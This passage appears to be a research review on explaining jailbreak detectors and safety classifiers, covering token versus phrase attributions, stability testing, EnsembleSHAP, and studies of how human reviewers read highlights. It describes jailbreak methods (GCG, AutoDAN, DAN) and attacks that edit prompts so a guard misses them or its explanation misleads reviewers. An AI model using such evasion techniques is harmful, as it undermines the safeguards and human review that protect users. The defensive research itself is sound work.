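Djema and colleagues also write that coverage stayed above 70% until they had inspected half the prompt, which implies that it fell. Recall, the share of the suffix found, can't fall as one inspects more tokens, so they probably measured precision, the share of inspected tokens that belong to the suffix. If so, both of the top two tokens came from the suffix, as did about 14 of the top 20. That would still be a good result, since a random order would average 50% at every point, but it is much weaker than finding the whole suffix in the top 5%.

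Deleting the 5% of tokens that SHAP ranked highest cut Vicuna's harmful replies from 100% to 20%, and deleting the top 20% cut them to about 5%. This doesn't show that SHAP found the whole suffix, because damaging part of it may be enough to stop it working. In a 40-token prompt, 5% is two tokens, and two tokens chosen at random would include at least one suffix token 76% of the time. The language model that judged the replies also counted nonsensical answers as not harmful, so deleting words from the request itself could have reduced the number of replies judged harmful.

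### The missing comparison on jailbreak detectors

No published study appears to compare tokens, phrases and longer spans as explanations of the same jailbreak detector. Amara and colleagues explained a chat model rather than a detector, Yin and colleagues scored only tokens, and Wang and colleagues compared how much text guards judge at once, not ways of explaining their decisions.

The closest direct test is by Sun and colleagues, who trained two small language models, BERT and BART, on inference and fact-checking. In these tasks the input has two parts, such as a claim and the evidence for it. They compared three kinds of explanation: single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of spans, with each pair taking one member from each part of the input. All three kinds covered the same number of tokens, and the researchers counted how often the label changed when they removed those tokens or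 kept only those tokens.

Single tokens had better comprehensiveness, while pairs of spans had better sufficiency. This may be because the best tokens to delete are scattered through the text, while a classifier can interpret a few continuous pieces better than isolated words. The random control doesn't show whether this is right, because Sun and colleagues matched the number of tokens but not the shape of the spans. Their span scores were also averages of token-pair scores, so the result might change if the classifier scored each span as a unit.

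On a jailbreak detector, the choice of measure could therefore determine which unit scores best. A few separate words might score higher on comprehensiveness, while the sentence that contains the request might score higher on sufficiency. Checking this would require running both tests on the same prompts, with equal numbers of words and random controls of the same shape.

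## Testing whether the explanation is stable

Running the same method on the same prompt again may produce different highlights. So may retraining the classifier, correcting a typo or dividing the text in a different place. A stability test makes one of these changes and keeps everything else fixed:

| Source of change | What to vary | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The explanation method's random seed | Classifier, prompt and units |
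| Retraining | The random seed used in training | Training data, prompt and explanation method |
| Harmless edits | Typos, wording or added filler | Classifier and explanation method |
| Unit boundaries | The segmenter's settings | Classifier, prompt and explanation method |

A sensible first test is to rerun the explanation method with different random seeds, which shows how much explanations differ when neither the classifier nor the prompt has changed. If a paraphrase changes the explanation no more than a new seed does, there is no evidence that the paraphrase mattered.

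### Measuring agreement

Suppose a method that uses random sampling explains the prompt "Tell me how to pick my neighbour's lock without a key before Friday" twice. The scores are invented:

| Phrase | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| how to pick | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| my neighbour's lock | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| without a key | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| before Friday | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Tell me | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two complete rankings:

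ρ = 1 − 6ΣΔ² / [d(d² − 1)]

Here Δ is the difference between a phrase's two ranks, and d is the number of phrases. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Two phrases have swapped places, so ΣΔ² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

Top-k overlap compares only the k highest-ranked units, which are usually all that a reviewer sees. The two runs share two of their top three phrases, so the overlap is 2/3 = 0.67. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared units by the number that appear in either list, which gives 2/4 = 0.50.

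An overlap of 0.67 is less impressive than it sounds, because two random rankings of five phrases would share 60% of their top three on average. For 200 tokens, chance overlap in the top three is only 1.5%. Comparing phrases with tokens therefore requires a correction for chance:

corrected overlap = (overlap − k/d) / (1 − k/d)

For the five phrases, the corrected overlap is (0.67 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.17. This is low, although the rank correlation is high and no score moved by more than 0.2. *LEMON* (2021), which presents a method for explaining whether two database records match, points out that showing only the top k features adds instability, because small changes can push a feature across the cut-off.

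Whether a method looks stable can depend on the similarity measure. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) searched for small wording changes that altered LIME's explanation of an encoder without altering the label. They counted an attempt as successful if the similarity between the explanations fell to a set threshold. At a threshold of 50%, attempts on descriptions of medical symptoms succeeded 98% of the time with Jaccard similarity and 24% of the time with rank-biased overlap. Rank-biased overlap compares the top one, top two, top three words and so on, giving less weight to each longer list.

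They also reject Kendall's tau, a common rank correlation, as far too sensitive. But their formula counts the positions at which two lists differ, whereas the usual one counts pairs of units whose order changes. Moving one word from first place to last changes every position, so their result may not apply to the usual version.

### Random sampling

One can test a method that samples by running it with perhaps ten different seeds and averaging the agreement over all pairs of runs. Leave-one-out, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values don't need this test, because they involve no sampling.

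LIME does need a stability test. *S-LIME* (2021) reports running LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, using 1,000 altered copies and selecting five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) changed the number of copies from LIME's default of 5,000 to other values between 1,000 and 7,000. Average similarity to the default explanation was 82% for tweets and 84% for symptom descriptions, but 71.5% for film reviews, which are much longer.

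Researchers found that explanations changed less as the number of copies grew, though each addition helped less than the last. A practical rule is to keep adding copies until the agreement between seeds stops rising. If agreement is still low when the computing budget runs out, using fewer, larger units may help.

### Retraining

Training also involves chance, because the seed can affect the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the output layer. Researchers can measure the effect on explanations by training several copies of the classifier that differ only in the seed and keeping those with about the same accuracy. They can then choose prompts that all the copies label the same way and explain those labels with a method that doesn't sample.

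In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 copies of an encoder for each task. They measured stability by correlating each copy's token scores with the average scores of the other copies. In one task, the encoder had to distinguish ten-word sentences containing "John" from otherwise identical sentences containing "James". The explanations were almost perfectly stable and assigned nearly all the credit to the name.

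The researchers then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The encoder could still learn the task perfectly, but the correlation for the second class fell to around 0.7. An explanation can only highlight words that are present, so there is no obvious word to highlight when the evidence is a missing word.

Explanations of "safe" labels may be less stable than explanations of "unsafe" ones, because a "safe" label often depends on the absence of anything harmful. This would affect a developer trying to find out why a guard missed an attack. Loncour and colleagues found a difference between classes in real news articles as well, though they didn't test safety classifiers.

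Other results on retraining are mixed. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) compared four copies of a text classifier with different starting weights. The Jaccard similarity of their top 25% of tokens was 0.33 to 0.44, so two copies shared 50 to 61% of those tokens. A training method designed to make explanations more robust raised the similarity to 0.41 to 0.56. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) found that retraining had a limited effect on relevance scores, though a larger one in longer sentences. The two papers used different explanation methods and measures, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

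Two retrained copies of a classifier can give the same labels for different reasons, in which case faithful explanations should differ. Low agreement between copies therefore doesn't always mean the explanation method is flawed. One way to check is to delete the words ranked highest in the first copy's explanation and run both copies on the edited text, then do the same with the second copy's top words. If each copy's score falls more when its own top words are deleted than when the other's are, the copies probably rely on different evidence.

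### Harmless edits

A typo or an added sentence may change the classifier's decision as well as the explanation. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) measures changes in the decision with a flip rate, the share of inputs whose label changes when retrieved text that doesn't affect whether the input is safe is added. It makes sense to check for flips first and then compare the log-odds, which can change a lot without a flip. If filler lowers the log-odds of "unsafe" from 6 to 0.5, the label stays the same, but a faithful explanation should reflect the drop.

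The test for typos should compare the misspelled word with the original word, even if the tokenizer splits the misspelling into several tokens. The test for added filler should rank only the original units, before and after the filler is added, and compare the two rankings. The filler's score should be close to zero if the classifier ignored it.

Paraphrases are harder to compare because few of the words may match. In one example from Burger and colleagues, "vomit" became "puked". Each word ranked about third in its explanation, but ordinary Jaccard similarity counts them as unrelated words. They therefore matched each replacement to its original and gave partial credit based on the similarity of their word vectors. On the symptom descriptions, this cut the success rate under Jaccard similarity from 98% to 8%, so most of the apparent instability came from counting synonyms as different words.

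Partial credit works when an edit replaces one word at a time. For a full paraphrase, it is easier to compare spans:

1. Divide both versions into spans with a clear role, such as a persona, a request or a deadline.
2. Match the spans by meaning, either by hand or by comparing sentence embeddings.
3. Score every span as a single unit in both versions.
4. Compare the scores of the matched spans, and report any spans without a match.

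The prompt "Tell me how to pick my neighbour's lock. I need to know by Friday" could be paraphrased as "By Friday I have to find out how someone could open the lock next door without a key." Both contain the same request and deadline. If the request scores 3.1 in the original and 2.8 in the paraphrase, and the deadline scores −0.3 and −0.2, the explanation has hardly changed, although comparing the top three words might suggest that it had.

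A paraphrase is a harmless edit only if it keeps the meaning, so a person should check the automatic matches. Embeddings can place "how to make it" close to "how not to make it".

*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) measured how paraphrasing film reviews affected explanations of three encoders. Its stability score fell by 9% to 23% in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and data split. The score varied far more between encoders than it did under paraphrasing. On the original test sentences from one dataset, RoBERTa scored 0.200 and DistilBERT scored 0.006, so a stability result for one guard is weak evidence about another.

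### Fewer units and moved boundaries

Larger units reduce sampling noise because there are fewer scores to estimate. With nine spans, Shapley values can be computed exactly, which removes the noise. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared token and sentence explanations of text classifiers. When they ran SHAP repeatedly on the same text, the top sentences varied less than the top tokens. Sentences also did better in their test of explanations from retrained models.

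Part of the improvement may be due to chance overlap, which is slightly higher for sentences than for tokens. In an eight-sentence review, the top 25% is two sentences, and two random selections would have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.18. For a long list of tokens, the average would be about 0.14.

Larger units have their own weakness, which is that moving a boundary by one word can change a whole span's score. Suppose the log-odds rise by 4 only when "pick" and "lock" are both present, and the rest of the prompt has no effect. The table gives the Shapley values for two ways of dividing the same words:

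| Division | First span | Second span |
|---|---|---|
| Tell me how to pick / my neighbour's lock | 2 | 2 |
| Tell me how to / pick my neighbour's lock | 0 | 4 |

Moving "pick" across the boundary doubles the second span's score and reduces the first span's score to zero. The word scores would be 2 for "pick" and 2 for "lock" with either boundary. Both span explanations are correct, but a reviewer who saw only one might draw the wrong conclusion about the opening words.

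One way to test for this is to run the segmenter with several maximum phrase lengths, or move each boundary by a word, and score the spans again. The spans won't match, so the comparison should use the words they highlight. In the example, the first division highlights all eight words and the second highlights four, so the Jaccard similarity is 4/8 = 0.50. If the highlighted text changes this much, it is better to merge neighbouring spans or show word scores beside the spans.

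### Stable explanations can be wrong

An explanation can be stable without showing anything about the classifier. A program that always highlights the longest word in a prompt would pass the sampling and retraining tests perfectly. Real methods can have the same problem. Leave-one-out, for example, gives the same scores on every run, even when it misses a request that the prompt repeats.

One test is to explain a classifier whose learned weights have been replaced with random ones. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) reports that explanations of untrained models performed better than random scores in a fidelity test. This suggests that part of what a method highlights comes from the text or the model's architecture rather than from what the classifier learned. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, the Jaccard similarity between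 explanations of trained and untrained models was 0.16 to 0.27 with ordinary training. Random selections would give about 0.14, so the explanations depended mostly on training.

A second check is to make a change that should affect the explanation, in which case high stability is a bad sign. Replacing "a Python process" with "a person" in "How do I kill a Python process?" changes the meaning of "kill". If the classifier's score rises sharply but the explanation stays the same, the explanation doesn't show why the score rose. After developers retrain a guard to give less weight to "ignore", that word's score in the explanation should usually fall.

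*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses "stability" in another sense. It keeps only the highlighted features, adds up to r others at random, and measures how often the prediction stays the same. LIME and SHAP explanations that overlapped heavily had very different results on this test, so explanations that look alike to a reader can differ greatly in how well their highlighted features support the prediction.

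### Manipulated explanations

An attacker may look for edits that change an explanation. Burger, Chen and Le showed that replacing a few less important words with near-synonyms can move important words down LIME's ranking while the label and the general meaning stay the same. In one medical example, which included the symptom "joint pain", two replacements moved "joint" from third place to eleventh.

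If someone did this to a blocked prompt, the guard would still block it, but a reviewer might see harmless highlights and overturn the decision. Burger and colleagues also warn that earlier work overestimated the problem by running LIME with only 500 copies, which makes its explanations unstable even without an attack. A fair test has to show that the edited text changes the explanation more than a new seed does.

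The opposite attack changes the label but keeps the explanation looking normal. An attacker might add or replace a few words so that a guard misses a harmful prompt, while the explanation still gives those words low scores. EnsembleSHAP offers some protection against this attack.

### EnsembleSHAP

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) explains the decisions of random-subspace classifiers, which run a base model on many random selections of the words in a text and combine the resulting labels by voting. An attacker who changes a few words affects only the selections that contain them, so the vote is harder to change than a single prediction.

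Their explanation reuses the votes. If the text has d words, a word's score is

score(i) = (1/d) · (share of selections containing word i that voted for the label)

Suppose a classifier checks every pair of words in "How to kill time", and the base model flags any pair containing "kill". It flags three of the six pairs, and "kill" scores 1/4 = 0.25 because all three of its pairs are flagged. Each of the other words has one flagged pair out of three, so each scores 1/12 ≈ 0.083. The four scores add up to 0.50, the share of votes for "unsafe".

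The other words get positive scores even though they never caused a flag, so only the ranking is meaningful. Wang and Jia prove that this ranking matches the ranking by Shapley values of the vote share if the classifier uses enough selections. Computing the scores takes about 0.03 seconds once the votes are available. Running LIME with 1,000 copies on a classifier that takes 1,000 votes would need a million runs of the base model.

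EnsembleSHAP also provides a certificate that if an attacker changes the label by altering at most T words, at least a certain number of the altered words will be among the explanation's top e words. To change the label, the attacker has to change many votes, and only votes on selections containing an altered word can change. The altered words therefore appear in many of the selections that produce votes for the new label, which raises their scores.

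The guarantee doesn't cover edits that keep the label and change only the explanation. Calculating it also requires the original text from before the attack, which an operator looking at a real jailbreak usually doesn't have. Wang and Jia measured the certificate on film reviews, news articles and images, but not on jailbreaks. For the reviews and articles, they used classifiers that kept 20% of the words in each selection.

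The proven guarantee would probably be much weaker for the jailbreak defence, which keeps 60% of the words. If an attacker changes three words in a long text, about half of the selections avoid all three when the classifier keeps 20% of the words, but only about 6% do when it keeps 60%. The proof also assumes that the label with the most votes wins, while the defence rejects a prompt if more than 10% of the votes are "harmful".

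This defence, RA-LLM, removes 40% of the words at random and gives the rest to a chat model, here Vicuna-7B. It looks for certain keywords in the reply to decide whether the vote is "harmful", and repeats this 500 times. Wang and Jia took jailbreaks that the defence had recognised and checked whether the explanation's top ten words came from the harmful request. GCG adds a nonsense suffix, while AutoDAN and DAN use readable wrappers:

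| Method | GCG | AutoDAN | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.651 | 0.306 | 0.137 |
| LIME | 0.654 | 0.335 | 0.332 |
| ICL | 0.544 | 0.252 | 0.078 |
| EnsembleSHAP | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.378 |

ICL shows a language model examples of which words were kept and what label resulted, and asks it to work out which words matter. With the top ten words, EnsembleSHAP did best on all three attacks, but its lead on GCG was tiny. With the top 20, LIME was slightly ahead on GCG (0.516 against 0.510), and EnsembleSHAP's lead over Shapley values on AutoDAN shrank to 0.312 against 0.297.

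The paper doesn't include a random ranking for comparison, but it prints one example of each attack. The request makes up about 56% of the words in the GCG example, 26% in the AutoDAN example and 14% in the DAN example. If these examples are typical, Shapley values did little better than chance on AutoDAN and no better on DAN, while EnsembleSHAP clearly beat chance on both.

The comparison still gives EnsembleSHAP an advantage, because Wang and Jia applied Shapley values and LIME only to the base model to save computation. Those methods explained one model's behaviour, while the test used prompts that the whole voting system had flagged. Finding the request also tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

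Wang and Jia tested faithfulness on two newer attacks against GPT-3.5 Turbo, treating every ten words as one unit because the prompts were long. Deleting the top 20% of units changed the defence's label for 88% of prompts from one attack and 94% from the other. These rates are high, but Wang and Jia give no results for deleting random units. The defence used 200 selections and kept 20% of the units in each, so every unit's score depends on about 40 votes. With so few votes, a unit's share can easily be off by 15 percentage points, and rerunning the explanation with a new seed could change the order of units with similar scores.

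## Testing whether people understand the explanation

Readers can misunderstand an explanation even if it is faithful and stable. In a heat map, for example, they are supposed to judge a word's importance by the strength of its colour alone, but in experiments the length of the word, the rest of the sentence and nearby colours also affected their judgment.

### How people read heat maps

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with the words in different shades of red. The shades were random, but supposedly showed how much each word mattered to a model that judges sentiment. Using random shades let the researchers study how people read colours regardless of which method produced them. Participants rated the importance of one word in each sentence from 1 to 7.

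Colour affected the ratings far more than anything else. But when two words had the same shade, participants tended to give the longer one a higher rating, up to a length of about eight letters, perhaps because it had a larger coloured area. They gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences and higher ratings to words with strongly positive or negative meanings. Their comments suggest that some confused how important a word was to the model with how important they thought it should be. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was hard to see why punctuation would be important.

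If a safety classifier reacts mainly to "how to", a reviewer might therefore underrate those short, harmless words and overrate "kill", even if the colours are correct. The evidence for this is mixed. Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then in English with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients. Word length had an effect in all three experiments, but emotional words had an effect in only one of the two that tested them.

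The third experiment also compared heat maps with bar charts, which show each score as a bar separate from the text. Bar charts removed the effect of word length, but participants still judged each word relative to the others in its sentence. A reviewer may therefore see the highest-scoring word in a prompt as strong evidence even when all the scores are low. The researchers also adjusted the shades to compensate for the errors they expected. This stopped ratings from drifting upwards during the experiment but produced a different distortion for word length.

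### The effect of neighbouring words

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether the colour of one word changes how important the next word looks, such as "York" after "New". Participants saw 150 sentences from Wikipedia and rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each was to a fact-checking model. The researchers analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores from a real language model.

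They counted two neighbouring words as a phrase if the words formed a small grammatical unit and often appeared together in Wikipedia. Then they used a statistical model to separate the neighbour's effect from the effects of the word's own colour, its length and other features. The table shows how a neighbour's score affected the rating:

| Neighbour | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | Pulled the rating towards the neighbour's score | No significant effect |
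| Right, same phrase | No significant effect | Pulled the rating for faintly coloured words, pushed it away for moderately coloured ones |
| Left, different phrase | Pushed the rating away | No significant effect |
| Right, different phrase | Pushed the rating away | No significant effect |

When words were coloured according to random scores, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important. A strongly coloured but unrelated neighbour made a word seem less important. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that people may read a familiar phrase as a whole but compare unrelated words with each other.

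The results with SHAP scores were different. The researchers think this may be because neighbouring words have related SHAP scores but unrelated random scores. The SHAP experiment also had fewer participants, so it could have missed some effects. Two of the three significant results with random scores had p-values of 0.038 and 0.049, and neither would remain significant after correcting for testing four kinds of neighbour. Neighbours probably affect how people read a word, but it isn't clear in which direction.

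These results are a reason to doubt word-level heat maps, because people may not read each word's score separately. They don't show that phrase-level displays work better, since every participant saw word scores. Giving a phrase a single colour would prevent its words from distorting how important each other looks, but long phrases might then look more important because they cover a larger area. The experiments also didn't involve safety classifiers or professional reviewers. Jacovi and colleagues present their study only as proof that such effects can occur in one plausible setting.

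### What people prefer

*Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023) proposes that phrases suit readers better than tokens for explaining how a translation differs from the original. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) argues that sentences provide context, while words are easier to understand at a glance. For example, highlighting a whole sentence can show that a reviewer used "worst" to describe the villain rather than the screenplay.

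Preference surveys give some support to these ideas. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake-review detection, most participants disliked word highlighting because it didn't connect the words to a reason. They suggested highlighting fewer words and adding notes on why those words mattered, although a few liked highlights for quick reading. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) found that people preferred a display that coloured every phrase of a chatbot's answer by how factual it was. However, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found no significant preference for finer units.

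People may like a display without understanding it any better. Comparing highlights with an expert's marks, as Islam and Surdeanu did for LEG's training labels, does not test understanding either, because it measures plausibility. To test whether people understand an explanation, researchers have to give them a task that uses it.

### Predicting the classifier's label

One such task is to predict what the classifier will do with a changed prompt. Participants see the original prompt, its label and an explanation, then guess the label for the new version. Another group does the same without the explanation. The benefit of the explanation is

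Δ = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose a guard blocks "How do I kill a Python process?" and the changed version is "How do I stop a Python process?" If the explanation highlights "kill", a participant should expect the guard to allow the new version. If it highlights "How do I", the participant should expect another block. Someone relying on common sense alone would make the same prediction whichever words were highlighted, so this test can show whether people have learned something about the guard.

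The changes need to be varied. If every change removes highlighted text and flips the label, participants can get a high score just by noticing the pattern. Some changes should affect only unhighlighted text, and about half of the labels should stay the same.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a prediction test to compare sentences with tokens, but a language model, GPT-5-mini, made the predictions instead of people. The models they explained answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini saw a passage, a question and a model's answer, then predicted how the same model would answer a second question about the passage. They did this for 1,204 pairs of questions, using MExGen to score the sentences and tokens. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

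| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and its top token | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top-ranked evidence, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The model's reason, written after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

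The top sentence helped a lot, while the top token made almost no difference. But a sentence contains much more text than a token, and Hong and Roth didn't control for the amount of text. Giving three tokens instead of one helped only slightly. Giving the top token along with the top sentence was less useful than giving the sentence alone.

Step-by-step reasoning helped most, probably in part because it contained information about the passage that helps predict any model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average.

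It's unclear whether people would benefit in the same way. GPT-5-mini received the explanations as plain text, without the colours that people misread. Sentences may also have an advantage in this task because one sentence often contains the answer to a question, whereas the evidence for a safety label may be spread across a prompt.

### Reviewing the classifier's decisions

Tests should also measure how explanations affect reviewers' accuracy and speed in judging whether a label is correct. *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) tested this with 480 crowdworkers. Each participant read 48 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and predicted what share of people would find each one toxic, choosing from four ranges.

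Some participants also saw a classifier's prediction, highlights or both. Carton and colleagues chose comments that the classifier would get wrong about half of the time, so an explanation couldn't improve accuracy just by persuading people to agree with it. Full highlights marked all the text that the classifier considered toxic, while partial highlights marked only the most toxic continuous piece. Keyword highlights marked single words chosen by a simpler model. The results were as follows:

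| Help provided | Accuracy (%) | False negatives (%) | False positives (%) | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 27.6 | 17.9 | 10.16 |
| Full highlights | 51.4 | 35.3 | 13.3 | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 52.5 | 31.5 | 16.0 | 11.87 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 52.4 | 33.7 | 13.9 | 9.95 |
| Prediction and partial highlights | 52.6 | 35.7 | 11.6 | 10.65 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 51.8 | 34.6 | 13.5 | 9.88 |

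None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy, but adding full highlights to a prediction saved almost two seconds per comment. The three types of highlight produced similar accuracy, but this doesn't isolate the effect of highlighting words rather than phrases, because the amount of highlighted text also varied and the keywords came from a different model. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about five percentage points, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

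Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, recruited 25 professional moderators from Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the general rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tagged spans. In a post comparing immigrants to parasites, for example, the tags marked "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

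The general rule had no effect on moderators' speed. Tagged spans saved them 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time, without a significant change in accuracy. That is about 18 minutes over 800 posts. With tagged spans, 36% of moderators got significantly faster and 12% got slower. All the slower moderators had seen the tagged posts first, so they may still have been getting used to the material.

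Most of the moderators (84%) preferred tagged spans but said they still had to read the posts for context. The tags explained how each span related to the policy, so the study doesn't show whether plain highlights would save time. Calabrese and colleagues also used mostly correct explanations written by people, because the best available model for producing them had an F1 score of only 53%.

The quality of an explanation can greatly affect how much it helps. In *BiasX* (2023), Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues gave crowdworkers written explanations of the prejudices implied by social media posts. On toxic posts that were hard to recognise, explanations written by experts improved performance by 7.2%, compared with 2.4% for explanations written by GPT-3.5.

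No published study seems to have tested explanations with people who review blocked prompts. Calabrese and colleagues studied the most similar job, moderating social media posts, but prompts can be much longer. A highlight might save more time in a long prompt, or it might lead the reviewer to skip context that makes the request harmless.

### Trusting a wrong decision

Highlights can make a wrong decision look right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an analysis of a harmful-content classifier, found that SHAP sometimes highlighted swearing or political jargon in false positives, even though the words weren't toxic in context. Such a highlight may correctly show which words influenced the classifier, but a reviewer could mistake it for evidence that the text is harmful.

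In *HoT* (2025), 63 students had up to two minutes to decide whether a language model's answer to a maths or reading question was correct. Some saw answers in which the model had highlighted key facts, and others saw the same answers without highlights:

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Accuracy on correct answers | 84.5% | 78.8% |
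| Accuracy on incorrect answers | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students who saw highlights decided about 24% faster but accepted many more wrong answers. Results varied a lot between students, so the gain in accuracy on correct answers could be due to chance, but the drop on incorrect answers is probably too large for that. The highlights marked facts in the question and answer rather than what had influenced the model, so the experiment shows only that highlighting can make an answer more convincing.

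The researchers argue that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because language models are usually right. By their figures, highlights do this only if more than about 75% of the model's answers are correct. In a queue of complaints about blocked prompts, the classifier may be wrong in well over a quarter of cases.

The absence of highlights can also mislead people. When Carton and colleagues showed participants full highlights without a prediction, participants missed 35.3% of toxic comments, compared with 27.6% when they had no help. The classifier tended to leave comments unmarked when it labeled them harmless, which may have reassured participants even when the label was wrong.

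Professional reviewers may be harder to mislead than crowdworkers. Calabrese and colleagues deliberately gave reviewers wrong explanations for a fifth of the posts. Half of these posts were harmless but had explanations that made them look hateful, and the other half were hateful but had the wrong explanation. The wrong explanations didn't significantly reduce accuracy on either kind of post. The researchers cite earlier work in which wrong explanations persuaded crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful.

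### A study comparing words, phrases and sentences

To find out which unit helps reviewers most, researchers could show them the same blocked prompts with different highlights. The study might work as follows:

1. Collect 100 blocked prompts and ask policy experts which blocks were correct. Choose the prompts so that 50 blocks are correct and 50 are wrong.
2. Use the same method to score words, phrases and sentences, running the classifier separately for each type of unit.
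3. Highlight the top sentence in one version of the prompt, then highlight about the same number of words in the other versions.
4. Show every reviewer all 100 prompts once, with 20 in each of the five conditions below. Rotate the conditions so that each prompt appears in all of them, but to different reviewers.
5. Vary the order of the conditions and provide practice prompts before each one.

For a prompt whose top sentence has 15 words, the conditions would be:

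| Condition | Highlighted text |
|---|---|
| No explanation | None |
| Words | The top 15 words |
| Phrases | The top phrases, with about 15 words in total |
| Sentence | The top sentence |
| Random phrases | Randomly chosen phrases, with about 15 words in total |

All five conditions would show the full prompt, the label and the probability of "unsafe". The highlights should all have the same shade, so that colour doesn't affect the comparison. Each prompt needs several sentences, because a reviewer would learn nothing from seeing the only sentence highlighted.

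The condition without an explanation shows whether highlights help at all. The random phrases show whether it matters which phrases are highlighted. A larger study could add random words and random sentences, and repeat the comparison with twice as much highlighted text in case the best unit depends on the amount.

The main measures would be the share of wrong blocks that reviewers overturn and the share of correct blocks that they uphold. The researchers should report the two separately, because an explanation that persuades reviewers to uphold every block would score 100% on correct blocks and zero on wrong ones. They should also record how long reviewers spend on each prompt, and ask how confident reviewers are in their decisions to see whether highlights make them more certain of their mistakes.

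A second session could use new prompts and ask reviewers to predict the classifier's label after a change to the text. Keeping this session separate would help reviewers avoid confusing what the classifier will do with what it should do. Questions about which display people prefer can wait until the end.

The number of reviewers depends on how small a difference the study needs to detect. Suppose reviewers overturn about 70% of wrong blocks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two conditions at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 1,300 judgments of wrong blocks in each condition. Each reviewer would provide ten of these per condition, so the study would need about 130 reviewers. Detecting a ten-point difference would require only about 33. These estimates assume that all judgments are independent, which isn't quite true when the same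 people and prompts appear repeatedly, so the researchers should check the numbers with a pilot study.
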